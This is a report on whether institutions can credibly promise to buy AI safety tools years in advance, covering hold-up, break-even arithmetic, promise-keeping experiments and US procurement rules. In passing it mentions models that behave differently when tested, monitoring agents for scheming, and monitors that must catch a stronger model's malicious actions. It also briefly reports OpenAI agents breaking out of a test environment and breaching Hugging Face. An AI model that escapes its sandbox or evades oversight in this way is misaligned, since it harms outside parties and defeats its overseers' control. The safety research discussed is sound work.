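# Which institutions could credibly commit to buy AI safety tools years ahead

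## Advance purchase commitments and the problem of being believed

An advance purchase commitment is a promise to buy a product that does not yet exist if it meets a stated specification when it arrives. Governments and charities have used such commitments to encourage companies to develop vaccines and diagnostic tests. Since at least 2024, people concerned about the risks of artificial intelligence have wondered whether such commitments could also work for safety tools, meaning products or services that test, monitor, explain or secure AI systems. A tool maker is the company, laboratory or team that would invest in such a tool. It need not be a frontier developer, meaning a company that trains the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. A frontier developer may be the tool maker's customer and may also be its competitor, since it can write its own safety software.

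Suppose a tool maker has an idea for an interpretability audit. Interpretability is the study of what goes on inside an AI model, and the audit would search a model's internals for, say, signs that it behaves differently when it detects a test. In this invented example, developing the method takes three years and $6 million, and each audit then costs $100,000 to carry out. No one has ordered an audit yet, but a buyer offers to pay $1 million each for ten of them in three years if the method passes certain tests. If it passes and the buyer pays, the tool maker will collect $10 million against costs of $7 million. Whether it should start hiring depends on whether it believes the buyer will keep the promise, and the buyer's good intentions are weaker evidence of that than one might expect.

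### Paying for effort and paying for results

The usual way to fund such work is a grant, which pays for effort. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) runs a £27 million grant programme called the Alignment Project, with £5.6 million of the money coming from OpenAI. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists a grant to Apollo Research to build safety tools that monitor AI agents for scheming. A grantee does not have to believe much about the distant future, because the funder pays while the work is under way and bears the risk that it produces nothing useful.

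Payment for results moves that risk to the tool maker. A prize is a lump sum for reaching a target, while an advance purchase commitment pays for the product itself. *Using Advance Market Commitments for Public Purpose Technology Development* (Ho and Taylor, 2021) counts this as an advantage over a prize, because the product then has real users, who help to improve it. An advance market commitment is a form of advance purchase commitment in which sponsors top up the price of each unit that users choose to buy, until a fixed fund runs out. For the audit, sponsors might set aside $8 million and add $800,000 to each sale to a frontier developer that chooses to buy at $200,000. If no frontier developer wants the audit, the tool maker gets nothing, even if the method works.

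Writers use these names differently. Ho and Taylor call any binding promise by a government agency to buy a future technology an advance market commitment. Thornton, Wilson and Gandhi (2022), in *"No Regrets" Purchasing in a pandemic*, call a deal with one named firm an advance purchase agreement or commitment, and an offer open to every qualifying firm an advance market commitment. Clancy, Esche and colleagues (2026), in *Selecting Innovation Funding Mechanisms*, adopt the top-up sense, which is the most useful for judging a buyer because it separates the party that pays from the party that decides whether each sale happens.

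A funder that commits to buy a tool pays nothing for failure and need not guess which team will succeed. But the tool maker has to finance itself until the purchase. Clancy and colleagues point out that private firms raise money at higher rates than governments do, that the gap compounds with every year of waiting, and that the teams who drop out for lack of cash may be the ones with the best ideas. Delaney argues in *AI safety prizes* that delay can help philanthropists whose investments are growing fast, because by paying later they could get more than twice as much for their money. A reader replied that this holds only if the funder expects better returns than the tool maker does. If both can double their money in a year, £2 million next year is worth no more to the tool maker than £1 million today. The reply seems right, and it means that a promised payment has to be larger than a grant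 to induce the same work, even if nobody doubts that the buyer will pay.

### Hold-up

In the audit example, three years later, the tool maker has spent its $6 million and the method passes. The buyer now offers $200,000 an audit instead of $1 million. Ten audits at that price bring in $2 million and cost $1 million to carry out, so the tool maker is $1 million better off accepting than refusing, and it accepts. It has still lost $5 million over the whole venture. The $6 million doesn't affect its decision because it can't recover that money either way, and the buyer knows this.

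Economists call this hold-up. Once the seller cannot recover its investment, the buyer uses its bargaining power to force down the price. Most of the damage happens before the seller invests, because a tool maker that foresees the $200,000 offer never starts. A buyer who would gladly have paid $1 million for the audits then gets none.

Having other customers gives a tool maker some protection, since it can refuse the low offer if there is a second bidder. So does a contract worded precisely enough for a court to apply. Clancy and colleagues describe a buyer who avoids paying by claiming that the product fell short of a vague target, which a court may have difficulty contradicting. They contrast a vague target, work to improve pandemic preparedness, with a precise one, a universal vaccine at least 75% effective against two genera of coronavirus. An audit that "improves understanding of the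 model" is a similarly vague target. A usable contract would, for example, require the audit to find, within two weeks, at least eight of ten hidden behaviours that an independent team has planted in a model.

Disputes over wording can arise even when the buyer isn't greedy. *Pulling on AI safety with money*, an entry in an essay contest about how the OpenAI Foundation should spend its funds, describes a competition in which the prize organisation XPRIZE added rules midway, and many teams left. Several remaining teams met the objective criteria they had been given, but a panel of judges failed them, and XPRIZE awarded no grand prize. This is one writer's brief account, and the judges may have had good reasons, but the contestants had spent their money either way.

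### Time inconsistency

A buyer's promise is time-inconsistent when making it now serves the buyer's interests but keeping it later will not. Suppose a foundation promises $5 million for the first open-source program that can detect a certain kind of sabotage in AI-written code. A team builds the program and publishes it. The foundation can now download it free, and it judges that the $5 million would do more good in a new project. Even an entirely public-spirited foundation that isn't haggling over the price would be tempted to spend the money there. The more single-mindedly it focuses on the good each dollar will do from now on, the stronger the temptation. Only a contract, or the fear that nobody will believe its next promise, might stop it.

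Events can also make a buyer regret its commitment. During the Zika epidemic of 2015–16, UNICEF, with $10 million from the US aid agency USAID, offered purchase agreements for rapid tests that met set standards of accuracy in outside laboratories. Three tests passed, and UNICEF committed to buying about 1.2 million units over three years. Thornton and colleagues report that the companies strongly suggested the offer had influenced their research spending, so it seems to have worked as intended. But the epidemic waned, and by 2022 no major new outbreak had created demand for the tests. Such agreements shift risk from the seller to the buyer, so buyers will sometimes regret making them. A tool maker has to consider what a buyer could do in that case.

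### Why a sincere buyer may still back out

A buyer who sincerely intends to buy may still fail to do so three years later. In the mid-2000s NASA awarded Kistler Aerospace a contract to resupply the International Space Station, then withdrew it amid legal and procurement challenges. Clancy and colleagues discuss the case because NASA's next scheme, an open competition with fixed payments for each milestone, helped SpaceX enter the business. For a supplier, the withdrawn contract is more instructive, because Kistler lost it even though NASA still wanted the cargo flown.

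Budgets can shrink or prove less firm than they sounded. TNW reports that Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic funder of AI safety work, expects its yearly spending to grow to several times that of the Gates Foundation. That figure depends on Anthropic and OpenAI completing their planned stock market listings. The funder's own head presents it as a projection, not a commitment, so a tool maker would be wrong to treat it as a promise.

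Leaders also change. A new director may inherit the bill for the audit when the tool maker has already spent its money and the tool is finished or nearly finished, so the director never needed the promise to get it built. The commitment is hardly safer before the tool exists, because a $10 million fund that looks idle is easy to cut. Clancy and colleagues observe that a scheme that pays only for success has little to show until it pays out, since the work it prompts is hard to see from outside, and is therefore hard to defend to people who expect visible progress.

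Priorities also change, and they change faster in AI than in most fields. Delaney thinks some interpretability problems would suit prizes, but warns that a prize for one approach might be much less relevant within a year. He points to the decline of sparse autoencoders, a technique for breaking a model's internal activity into recognisable features. By 2029, a specification written in 2026 could describe an audit for a kind of model that nobody runs any more, and the buyer would then owe $10 million for something it couldn't use.

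Ho and Taylor met a similar difficulty in planning a commitment for quantum computers. Their plan fixed the total sum of money and let an industry body, with government involved, revise the specification as the technology advanced. This keeps the purchase useful, but it brings back hold-up, because whoever can revise the specification can move it beyond what the tool maker has built. The buyer is tempted to abandon the purchase if the specification is rigid and can use revisions to get out of it if the specification is flexible, so a commitment for safety tools will carry some of both risks.

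### Why safety tools have few natural customers

This would matter little if the tool maker could sell to someone else. A firm that builds accounting software doesn't need a purchase commitment, but much of the benefit of safety tools goes to people who never pay for them. If an audit finds a dangerous flaw before a frontier developer releases its model, the developer benefits, but so do its users, the people its users deal with, and rival companies that the scandal would also have hurt.

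Vaccines show how far a product's price can fall below its value to society. The Center for Global Development (CGD), a think tank that studies aid and development, cites an estimate that the capacity to make three billion courses of COVID-19 vaccine a year was worth $5,800 per course to the world. Buyers paid between $6 and $40. CGD adds that a few dominant buyers can bargain the price down until it no longer covers the cost of invention. We found no comparable estimate for AI safety tools, and the gap may be much smaller. But few companies train frontier models, which fits CGD's condition of a market dominated by a few large buyers.

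Some private demand exists. *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification*, an essay from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a policy think tank, compares today's AI market to the used-car market before the odometer, when sellers knew how worn a car was but buyers did not. The odometer let honest sellers prove a car's mileage. Frontier developers would similarly like to prove claims about their models, and their customers would like to check those claims. But IFP expects that companies will not build the verification hardware on their own, or not in time, because no single firm has the right mix of skills, resources and incentives.

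It is also awkward for a frontier developer to buy an audit of itself. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* uses the collapse of Enron to argue that financial dependence undermines oversight, and describes the philanthropic money that has filled the gap as unpredictable and insufficient. In one recent case, philanthropy had paid to build the expertise a developer needed. When OpenAI's agents broke out of their test environment and breached the company Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI brought in Redwood Research as one of two outside investigators. Redwood relies on philanthropy, TNW notes, including a grant of about $36.6 million from Coefficient Giving in November 2025.

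### What people have proposed for AI safety

The most formal proposal found so far is *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership*, a policy memo that a fellow of the Federation of American Scientists wrote with a planned 2025 update of the federal AI research strategy in mind. It recommends that Congress fund interpretability through several channels, including advance market commitments and "buyer-of-first-resort" arrangements, in which federal agencies would be the first customers for interpretability platforms. The memo gives no funding amount, specification or contract terms.

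The other proposals are informal. Delaney suggests an advance market commitment to buy a set number of devices that would convert data centres to "inference-only" use, so that they could run existing AI models but not train new ones. *Pulling on AI safety with money* proposes spending a few million dollars on lawyers, economists and safety researchers to draw up a list of outcomes with prices attached, perhaps $1.2 billion for automating one kind of interpretability research. Investors could then back whoever wants to try. In June 2024, a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post *How to start an advance market commitment (AMC)* wrote that a group was thinking about such a commitment for "AI safety credits" and invited collaborators.

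Specialists in advance purchase commitments have so far worked on other problems. CGD's August 2026 list of designed schemes, aimed at donors made rich by AI, totals $10 billion to $12 billion and covers vaccines, diagnostics, water sensors and livestock methane, but not AI safety. IFP wants a three-year research programme of about $30 million for its verification hardware, which would pay for effort rather than results. We found no commitment to buy an AI safety tool that had money and terms behind it, though we could easily have missed a private contract.

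There may be a good reason for the gap. Clancy and colleagues use AI safety as their example of a problem that policymakers can name without knowing what a solution would look like or how to test for one. For such problems, they rule out fixed-target prizes and advance market commitments, and favour research contracts and actively managed programmes. American biofuel policy shows what can go wrong. In 2007 Congress required fuel suppliers to blend in rising volumes of biofuel. Guaranteed demand was enough for corn ethanol, which used a mature process. But cellulosic ethanol still needed scientific advances, output fell far short, and the government repeatedly cut the required volumes.

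The objection is strong against a promise to buy "safety" and weaker against a promise to buy a particular tool. In Delaney's rough ordering, hardware that verifies how a data centre uses its chips is the easiest to specify, followed by monitors that must catch a stated share of a stronger model's malicious actions on a limited computing budget. Solutions to alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals that people intend, are almost impossible to specify in a contract. The interpretability audit falls in the middle. A test with planted behaviours can be exact, but the FAS memo concedes that standard measures of interpretability may still be premature, and it reports industry projections of five to ten years before anyone reliably understands the inside of a model. A three-year promise would therefore have to cover something narrower than reliable understanding.

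### Who might make the promise

Five kinds of institution could plausibly offer to buy the audit. Public procurement agencies buy for governments and have the most money, but legislatures usually release it for limited periods. Government AI safety institutes, such as AISI, test advanced models themselves and are well placed to write a meaningful specification. Insurers would want safety tools that reduce the claims they pay when an AI system causes a loss. Philanthropic funders can, as CGD argues, commit money beyond annual budgets and election cycles, though for some of them the money depends on how well AI companies do. Consortia of frontier developers would pool funds from the companies that would use the tools. That makes them the closest to natural customers, but also gives them the most to lose if an audit finds a problem.

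## How a tool maker can test a promise to buy

A tool maker can put the same four questions to any of these buyers, and it makes sense to ask them in this order:

1. Does the buyer control the money until the payment date?
2. What could a court order the buyer to pay?
3. What would tempt the buyer to back out?
4. What has the buyer done with its earlier promises?

If an independent holder already has the money and must release it when the tool passes, it hardly matters what the buyer will want in three years. If the buyer keeps the money, the tool maker needs a court that would order payment. Without one, payment depends on whether the buyer still wants to pay, and if it might not, its past conduct is about the only evidence left of whether it will.

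### Where to find the answers

A tool maker can check the buyer's budget horizon, the period for which the buyer already controls the money it would spend. A buyer with a one-year budget that promises $10 million in three years is predicting what somebody else will give it. If the buyer is a public body, the tool maker should read the appropriation, a legislature's legal permission to spend a given sum in a given period. If it is a foundation or a company, the tool maker should read the latest audited accounts and the board resolution that sets the sum aside. The buyer may also have put the money in escrow, where an independent holder keeps it and releases it when stated conditions are met. The tool maker should then check the escrow agreement for any clause that lets the buyer take the money back.

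Kremer, Levin and Snyder (2020) built the first formal model of an advance market commitment in *Designing Advance Market Commitments for New Vaccines*. They find that the basic form of the commitment gives a supplier no reason to invest if the donor can move the fund to other uses. When the two sides bargain, each dollar from the fund then costs the donor a dollar, just as it would without a fund. Giving the supplier a right to sue over the diversion restores the incentive.

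What a court could order depends mostly on the signed contract, since a press release or a minister's speech will rarely give it anything to enforce. The clauses that matter set out the specification, who judges whether the tool meets it, when the buyer can end the contract, and what the buyer owes if it does. A tool maker with even odds of success needs its successes to pay for its failures, so it loses money on average if a buyer repays only its costs when a tool succeeds. Lawsuits are also slow, and a small company may not last until the end of one. If a tool maker needs a 15% yearly return, $40 million won after two years in court is worth about $30 million on the day the payment fell due, before lawyers' fees.

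No single document lists a buyer's temptations to break its promise, so the tool maker has to write the list itself. It can imagine that the tool is finished and works, and that payment is due, then ask what the buyer would gain only by paying. The contract's delivery clause matters because a buyer that already has the software loses little by refusing to pay. The buyer's published strategy and accounts show what else it could do with the money. Election dates or board members' terms show who will probably be in charge when payment is due. For the interpretability audit, the list might include a cheaper rival method, a new kind of model that the audit can't examine, and a finding that would embarrass the buyer.

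A tool maker can check the buyer's record in contract award notices, annual accounts, auditors' reports and court filings, and by telephoning earlier suppliers. It should look for promises the buyer came to regret, since keeping a promise that still suits the buyer proves little. In UNICEF's commitment to buy Zika tests, for example, the purchases due after the epidemic waned would be the most informative. A new institution has no record, so a tool maker has to judge its promise by the answers to the other three questions.

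### When the investment pays

The answers change two numbers in the tool maker's calculation. The payment probability is the tool maker's estimate of the chance that the buyer will pay if the tool meets the specification. The fallback payment is what the tool maker still receives if the buyer backs out, from sales to others plus any cancellation charge or damages.

Suppose developing the tool costs I, which the tool maker has to spend now. The tool has a chance s of meeting the specification. If it does, the buyer pays V with probability q, and otherwise the tool maker receives the fallback payment W. A tool that works therefore brings in qV + (1 − q)W on average. A tool that fails brings in nothing, so the average over both outcomes is s times that amount. The money arrives in T years, and a tool maker that needs a yearly return of r divides it by (1 + r)^T to find what it is worth today.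 Investing makes sense if

s[qV + (1 − q)W] / (1 + r)^T ≥ I.

V and W should be net of the cost of delivering the tool, such as the $100,000 cost of each audit. The required return should not include a premium for the risk that the tool fails or the buyer defaults, because s and q already include those risks. q covers every way the maker of a working tool can go unpaid, including an honest test that wrongly rejects the tool.

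For example, a tool maker might spend $10 million on a tool with an even chance of working, then wait three years for payment. A buyer has promised $40 million for a working tool, which would otherwise sell for $5 million. If the tool maker requires a 15% annual return, it needs $15.2 million back after three years. Since only half of such attempts succeed, a success has to bring in $30.4 million on average. A working tool brings in at least $5 million, so the promise has to add an average of $25.4 million. The buyer adds $35 million if it keeps the promise, so the tool maker should not invest if it thinks the chance of that is below about 73% (25.4 divided by 35).

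The promise has to last through three years of budgets, elections and changes of strategy. If it has a 90% chance of lasting each year, its chance of lasting all three is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 72.9%, just above the 72.6% the project needs to break even. With an 85% chance each year, the probability of payment falls to 61% and the project fails the test. The buyer could make the project break even again by raising the payment to about $46.4 million. It could instead agree in advance to a $12 million cancellation charge (US procurement law provides for a version of these), which would raise the fallback payment to $17 million and lower the break-even probability to about 58%.

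| Illustrative case | Payment probability | Value today of investing $10 million |
|---|---|---|
| Payment is certain | 100% | $13.2 million |
| 90% chance of surviving each year | 72.9% | $10.03 million |
| 85% chance of surviving each year | 61.4% | $8.7 million |
| 85%, with the payment raised to $46.4 million | 61.4% | $10.0 million |
| 85%, with a $12 million cancellation charge | 61.4% | $10.2 million |
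| 90%, but payment comes after four years | 65.6% | $8.0 million |

The higher price costs the buyer another $6.4 million if it keeps its promise, while the cancellation charge costs it nothing unless it backs out. The charge may also make backing out less likely, an effect the calculation ignores. A buyer that means to pay should therefore prefer to offer the charge, so a refusal to discuss one is some evidence that the buyer doesn't mean to pay.

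A later payment is worth less to the tool maker because it waits longer for the money and the promise has more time to fail. If payment comes after four years instead of three, a promise with a 90% chance of surviving each year is no longer close to enough. If the tool's chance of success is below about 38%, a payment of $40 million is too small even when the buyer is certain to keep its promise.

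Nobody can estimate a payment probability to within a percentage point, so the gap between 72.9 and 72.6 is too small to justify investing. It is more useful for the tool maker to work out the break-even probability first, then judge whether the four answers support a probability that high. A decent buyer with a vague contract might be enough if the break-even is 40%, but almost nothing less than money in escrow would be enough at 95%.

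### How hold-up lowers investment

The investment condition assumes the promised payment is fixed, but a buyer may reopen the price once the tool exists. Kremer and colleagues modelled how much less a supplier invests when it expects this. In their model, a donor pays for a vaccine that a poor country needs and a firm could supply. The donor announces its terms, and the firm then spends money on research, a factory, or both. The donor and the firm bargain only after that money is spent. The firm gets a share β of the gain to be divided, ranging from 0 if it has no bargaining power to 1 if it has all of it.

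Suppose a vaccine already exists and needs only a factory. Let c be the cost of making one more dose, k the yearly cost of the factory capacity for it, and p what the dose is worth to the donor. If the donor owned the firm, it would add capacity as long as p was at least c + k. A separate firm has already paid for its factory when bargaining starts, so the two sides divide only p − c. The firm gets a share β of that, which must cover k. It therefore adds capacity only if p is at least c + k/β, which is more than c + k whenever β is less than 1.

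To illustrate the size of the effect, suppose each dose costs $1 to make and $2 in capacity, and the two sides have equal bargaining power. The first doses are worth $11 each to the donor, and each extra million doses a year lowers that value by $1. A donor that owned the firm would build capacity for eight million doses a year, the point where a dose is worth the $3 it costs. A separate firm would stop at six million, where a dose is worth $5, because its half of the $4 gain over production cost only just covers the $2 of capacity. The next two million doses would not be made, even though they are worth more than they cost. The firm would build less if it had less bargaining power, and nothing if it had almost none.

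Kremer and colleagues find that the basic form of an advance market commitment, with the whole subsidy fund locked in escrow at the start, adds no capacity for a single firm with a finished vaccine. A firm with a smaller factory draws the fund down more slowly, but the remainder earns interest, so the firm gets the same value as it would with a larger factory. It takes its share of the fund and still builds for six million doses. Competition between firms doesn't change this result as long as they would use all their capacity.

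### Why near and distant products need different promises

For a product near completion, the payment has to rise with the amount supplied. Under a supply commitment, a firm that supplies half of a target quantity can collect at most half of the fund, so a larger factory earns more. A forcing contract pays the subsidy only if the firm supplies the full stated quantity. In the model, a well-chosen forcing contract leads the firm to build as much capacity as a donor would if it owned the firm, which is enough for eight million doses in the invented example.

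In 2007, the Gates Foundation and a group of countries pledged $1.5 billion to the first large advance market commitment, for a vaccine against pneumococcus, the leading cause of severe pneumonia. The vaccine was already in late development, and only two suppliers were viable at first. An expert group recommended replacing the basic design with a supply commitment, and the programme adopted this change before its launch in 2009. Kremer, Levin and Snyder were all in that group, so their model supports advice they had helped to give. They note that the US government's contract with Pfizer for a COVID-19 vaccine, about $2 billion for the first 100 million doses, resembles a forcing contract.

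If nobody has invented the product yet, the firm must first decide whether to begin research. That decision depends on the total reward, so even the basic fund can work. Suppose research costs R and the firm expects a profit of π without any commitment. It will start with a fund of size F if π + βF is at least R, where β is the share of the fund it expects to keep after bargaining. With equal bargaining power, that share is half, so a firm that is $5 million short needs a fund of $10 million. The firm can't expect to keep the whole fund, even though the money is locked up, because each sale in the basic version of the model needs the agreement of both sides.

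A promise to buy can fail this test even when the money is safe in escrow. Suppose an independent holder has the $40 million from the earlier example and needs both sides' signatures to release it, and the two sides split it evenly. The tool maker then gets $20 million if the tool works. Allowing for the even chance of failure and the three-year wait, that is worth $6.6 million today, so the tool maker should not spend $10 million to get it. V has to be the sum the tool maker expects to receive, which will be close to the promised sum only if it can claim payment without the buyer's consent.

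It is also harder to write a specification that excludes every useless product when the product is years away. In the model, a firm can skip the research and make something that meets the wording but helps nobody. Refusing it would leave the money stuck in escrow, so the donor and the firm both do better by approving it and dividing the fund. If the donor is allowed to interpret the specification strictly, the hold-up problem returns.

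Kremer and colleagues would make the country pay a small part of the price, a copayment they call a "kill switch". The country has no share in the fund, so it won't pay even a little for a useless vaccine, and the firm receives no subsidy unless the country buys. A frontier developer would also pay $200,000 of its own money for each subsidised audit described in the previous section. But a country that buys a vaccine wants it to work, whereas a frontier developer might well prefer an audit that finds nothing. The developer's willingness to pay is therefore a weaker sign that the tool is any good, and it might decline an audit because the audit works.

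A commitment to buy a distant product can cost the donor less than a commitment to buy one near completion, even though it has to cover the research. Early on, neither side knows what production will cost. Near completion, the firm usually knows and the donor doesn't, so the donor may have to leave a low-cost firm some extra profit to get the right quantity from it. In the pneumococcal programme, the expert group struggled to narrow the range of plausible costs, and critics later said that the programme had overpaid. A tool maker should also consider that if its tool turns out cheap to make, the promised price will look too generous when payment is due, and the buyer may be tempted to break its promise.

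### Experiments on hold-up and promises

The model assumes that the donor cannot take back the money in the fund. It does not show how often people keep promises when nothing forces them to, which economists have studied mainly with students playing for small sums.

In *Promises, Threats and Fairness* (2004), Ellingsen and Johannesson studied hold-up with a game played by 103 pairs of students in Stockholm. One student, the seller, could invest 60 Swedish kronor, then about $8, to create 100 kronor. If the seller invested, the other student, the buyer, proposed how to divide the 100. If the seller refused the offer, neither student got any of the 100, and the seller lost the 60. Each pair played once, anonymously. If everyone cared only about money, no seller would invest, because the buyer would offer almost nothing and the seller, having already spent the 60, would accept.

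In the version without messages, 14 of 40 sellers invested, and they lost about 13 kronor each on average. When buyers could first send a written message, 16 of 30 sellers invested. The rise from 35% to 53% could be chance, but the average offer clearly improved, from 49 kronor to 70, and investing became profitable. Ten of the 16 sellers had invested after an explicit promise of 70 or 80 kronor, and all ten buyers kept their word. Buyers had made 17 such promises, though, so a promise alone failed to persuade seven sellers, even though the buyers would quite possibly have kept it.

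Threats worked less well. In a version where sellers sent the messages, nine sellers who invested threatened to reject any offer below a stated amount. Five buyers offered less anyway, and only one seller carried out the threat. A tool maker with a finished audit would have the same trouble if it threatened to walk away from a low price. In a related experiment, reported in *Is There a Hold‐up Problem?*, Ellingsen and Johannesson (2004) had both sides bargain by naming their demands. Investment was again low without messages, and messages from one side helped the pairs agree, but not perfectly.

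Contracts can do more than messages, but how much more depends on their form. In *Contracts and Capacity Investment in Supply Chains* (Davis and Leider, 2015), 230 students played suppliers and retailers over ten rounds. A supplier could spend 35 to double its capacity, which would bring in 50 in extra revenue on average, so it needed 70% of that revenue to break even. When the two sides bargained after the investment, suppliers received about half and invested only 30% of the time. Agreeing a price per unit beforehand raised the rate to 35%, a difference that could be chance. Adding a commitment to buy a minimum quantity raised it to 52%. The rate was highest, at 87%, under a contract in which the retailer also promised a fixed fee if the supplier invested, to be returned if the supplier could not deliver.

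In theory, the minimum quantity could have worked as well as the fee. Davis and Leider found that the students haggled over the price per unit, settled near the middle of the range because it looked fair, and paid little attention to the fee or minimum quantity. At those prices, most fees were large enough to make the investment worthwhile, but about half of the quantity commitments were too small. Buyers and tool makers with lawyers may be more careful. Still, a fixed payment due when the tool passes its test is easier to compare with the development cost than a promised number of orders.

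The rules of that experiment prohibited the renegotiation that a tool maker fears. *Can contracts solve the hold-up problem?* (Hoppe and Schmitz, 2011) reports another experiment, with 960 participants. Standard theory predicts that a contract is useless if the parties can always renegotiate it, but in this second experiment option contracts still significantly improved the incentive to invest.

### From students to institutions

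Unlike a student, an institution may lose the person who made the promise before the payment date, and a group usually decides whether to pay. Experimenters have partly captured these differences.

On the first, the closest evidence comes from *Why Do People Keep Their Promises?* (Vanberg 2008). Pairs of students exchanged messages, and then a computer picked one student in each pair to make a choice. That student could keep €14 and leave the partner with nothing, or take €10 and give the partner a five-in-six chance of €12. Most had promised to be generous. Before the choice, the computer swapped the partner for a stranger in half of the pairs. The student who chose knew about the swap and could read what somebody else had promised the stranger. The stranger didn't know about the swap, so had as much reason to expect generosity as the original partner.

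Students who had made a promise and stayed with the same partner were generous 73% of the time. Those who had made a promise but were switched to a partner who had received a promise from someone else were generous 54% of the time, about the same as the 52% among students who stayed with their partner and had promised nothing. People seem to feel bound by their own promises but hardly at all by those they take over from others. A new director of an agency or foundation is in a similar position, although Vanberg did not test this. Unlike the students, however, the director inherits the institution's contracts and reputation.

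Groups may keep promises less often than individuals, which would make an institution's promise to buy less reliable. *Teams Promise But Do Not Deliver* (Nielsen, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2019) compared individual students with teams of two in a game of trust. The first player could take a safe $5 or rely on the second player to cooperate. The second player could send a message beforehand, and the first could never be sure afterwards whether a payoff of zero was due to betrayal or bad luck. Individuals and teams made clear promises about equally often, in 57% and 56% of cases, but individuals kept 60% of those promises and teams kept only 27%. Teams that could not send a message cooperated 21% of the time, almost as often as teams that had promised to.

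The researchers then let one team member decide alone while the other received the same payoff. These deciders cooperated more often than individuals did, so sharing the money probably wasn't what made the teams unreliable. It seems more likely that talking it over helped team members justify keeping the money.

These percentages don't estimate how likely a buyer is to pay on a $40 million contract. The students played for a few dollars, decided within minutes and stayed anonymous, so they could break a promise without losing future business. A government agency or foundation that refused to pay for a working tool would have to explain itself to other suppliers, and perhaps to a court. But the students also had no budget cuts or elections to use as an excuse. In Nielsen and colleagues' game, the second player could also hide a betrayal. A buyer can't hide a missing payment, but if it claims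 that the tool fell short of a vague specification, the tool maker may never know whether the claim was sincere.

The experiments are better evidence about which assurances to discount. A personal assurance from the official who negotiates the deal deserves the least weight if that official will be gone by the payment date or if a committee will make the decision. The tool maker can ask who will approve the payment in three years and whether that person or committee will have any discretion once the tool passes its test.

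## Buying through United States procurement agencies

US agencies can spend only what Congress appropriates, and Congress passes most appropriations one year at a time. A payment due in three years therefore usually needs approval from a Congress that voters have not yet elected. An agency can still bind itself to pay for a safety tool in 2029, but only by certain legal routes, and some documents that look like promises commit it to almost nothing.

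### How long the money lasts

An appropriation sets how long an agency has to obligate the money, which means committing it through a contract or something equally binding. Annual appropriations last one fiscal year, from 1 October to 30 September. Multi-year appropriations last a longer fixed period. Congress usually gives the Defense Department two years to obligate research money and three years for most equipment. No-year appropriations have no deadline.

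After an annual or multi-year appropriation expires, the agency has another five years to pay for what it ordered before the expiry. If an agency signed a contract for the earlier example's $40 million tool in fiscal 2027, and obligated the whole price from that year's money, it could pay until 30 September 2032. The purchase has to meet a real need of the period for which Congress voted the money, so an agency can't use this year's budget to buy audits it won't need until 2029. A three-year project to develop one tool can meet this test, because a partly built tool would be of no use. But agencies often fund research one year at a time, and then the tool maker can count only on the money already obligated.

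The type of appropriation also affects how tempting it is to cancel. If the agency obligated annual money from fiscal 2027 and cancels the tool in 2029, it can't spend the $40 million on a new project, because that appropriation has expired. It could if it had obligated no-year money, which never expires. A new director therefore gains most by canceling a purchase made with no-year money, even though a tool maker might prefer that kind of funding.

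The Antideficiency Act bars federal officials from committing more money than Congress has appropriated, or committing it before Congress appropriates it, unless another statute allows it. A deliberate violation is a crime punishable by up to two years in prison, although almost no one has been prosecuted. An agency with $5 million therefore can't sign an unconditional promise to pay $40 million in 2029. It can sign a contract that makes payment depend on future appropriations, but if Congress then appropriates nothing, the supplier usually has no claim beyond what the contract provides for that case.

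The supplier is safer once Congress has appropriated the money. In Salazar v. Ramah Navajo Chapter (2012), an appropriation was large enough to pay any one of several contractors but not all of them. The Supreme Court held that the government owed each of them the full amount, so an agency can't escape a contract merely by spending the money on somebody else.

### What an agency can sign

Most federal purchases follow the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), which the government has been rewriting since 2025. *FAR Council Issues Second Round Of FAR Overhaul Proposed Rules* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, reports that eight of 12 planned proposals had been published by September 2026 and gives no date for the final rules. Almost every agency already follows the new wording under interim orders, so a tool maker should read that version.

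A multi-year contract covers between one and five years of an agency's needs without requiring the agency to renew it each year. The law firm Holland & Knight (2025) notes that the rewrite of the Federal Acquisition Regulation kept the five-year limit. Under Part 17 of the new text, published as *FAR Overhaul*, the agency can obligate either the whole price or the first year's price plus anything it might owe for cancelling or terminating, so in both cases it has the money for an exit payment from the start.

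If Congress doesn't fund a later year, the agency cancels the rest of the contract and pays a cancellation charge, up to a ceiling the contract sets for each year. A civilian agency must notify Congress at least a month before signing a contract with a ceiling above $20 million. The threshold is $200 million for the Defense Department, NASA and the Coast Guard. The charge repays one-off costs, such as preliminary design, that the supplier expected to recover over the full contract, and the standard clause adds a reasonable profit on those costs. It doesn't cover the profit the supplier expected from the cancelled years. The $12 million charge in the earlier calculation is therefore about the most a tool maker could expect for a tool that costs $10 million to develop.

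The conditions for using a multi-year contract are a bigger obstacle. A civilian agency must have a need that is "reasonably firm and continuing". The Defense Department, NASA and the Coast Guard can sign one for supplies only if the design is stable and the technical risks are not excessive, which rules out a tool that nobody has invented. A multi-year contract suits an agency that wants to buy a proven audit every year, but it would do little to get a new audit invented.

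An option binds only the supplier, though it can make a contract look like a multi-year commitment by the agency. Suppose an agency signs a contract for one interpretability audit at $1 million, with options for nine more at the same price. A press release might call this a $10 million contract, but the agency owes only $1 million. The tool maker must carry out the other nine audits if the agency asks, even if market prices have risen. Before exercising an option, an official has to confirm that money is available, that the need still exists and that the price is fair in the current market, so the agency can decline the remaining audits if prices fall.

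ExecutiveGov's *FAR Council Seeks Comments on FAR Parts 16, 17, 35 Overhaul* (2026) describes a proposal to drop a general five-year limit on contract length, leaving only statutory limits. The proposal would also let the agency and supplier postpone an option deadline that falls during a lapse in government funding. Longer contracts with options would bind the supplier for longer, but not the agency.

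Other transaction agreements are contracts outside the FAR that Congress lets some agencies, including the Defense Department, use for research and prototypes. A small tool maker may find them easier, because most federal accounting rules don't apply and the two sides can negotiate the termination payment. The Defense Department can order production without another competition if it chose the prototype's maker by competition and the prototype succeeds. But it doesn't have to order anything, and the Antideficiency Act still applies.

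For the $40 million tool, a good agreement of this kind would obligate the purchase price at signing, state who runs the acceptance test, and specify what the agency owes if it withdraws. An agency may resist obligating the money at signing, because that ties up $40 million for three years on a tool with an even chance of failing.

### What a supplier recovers after termination

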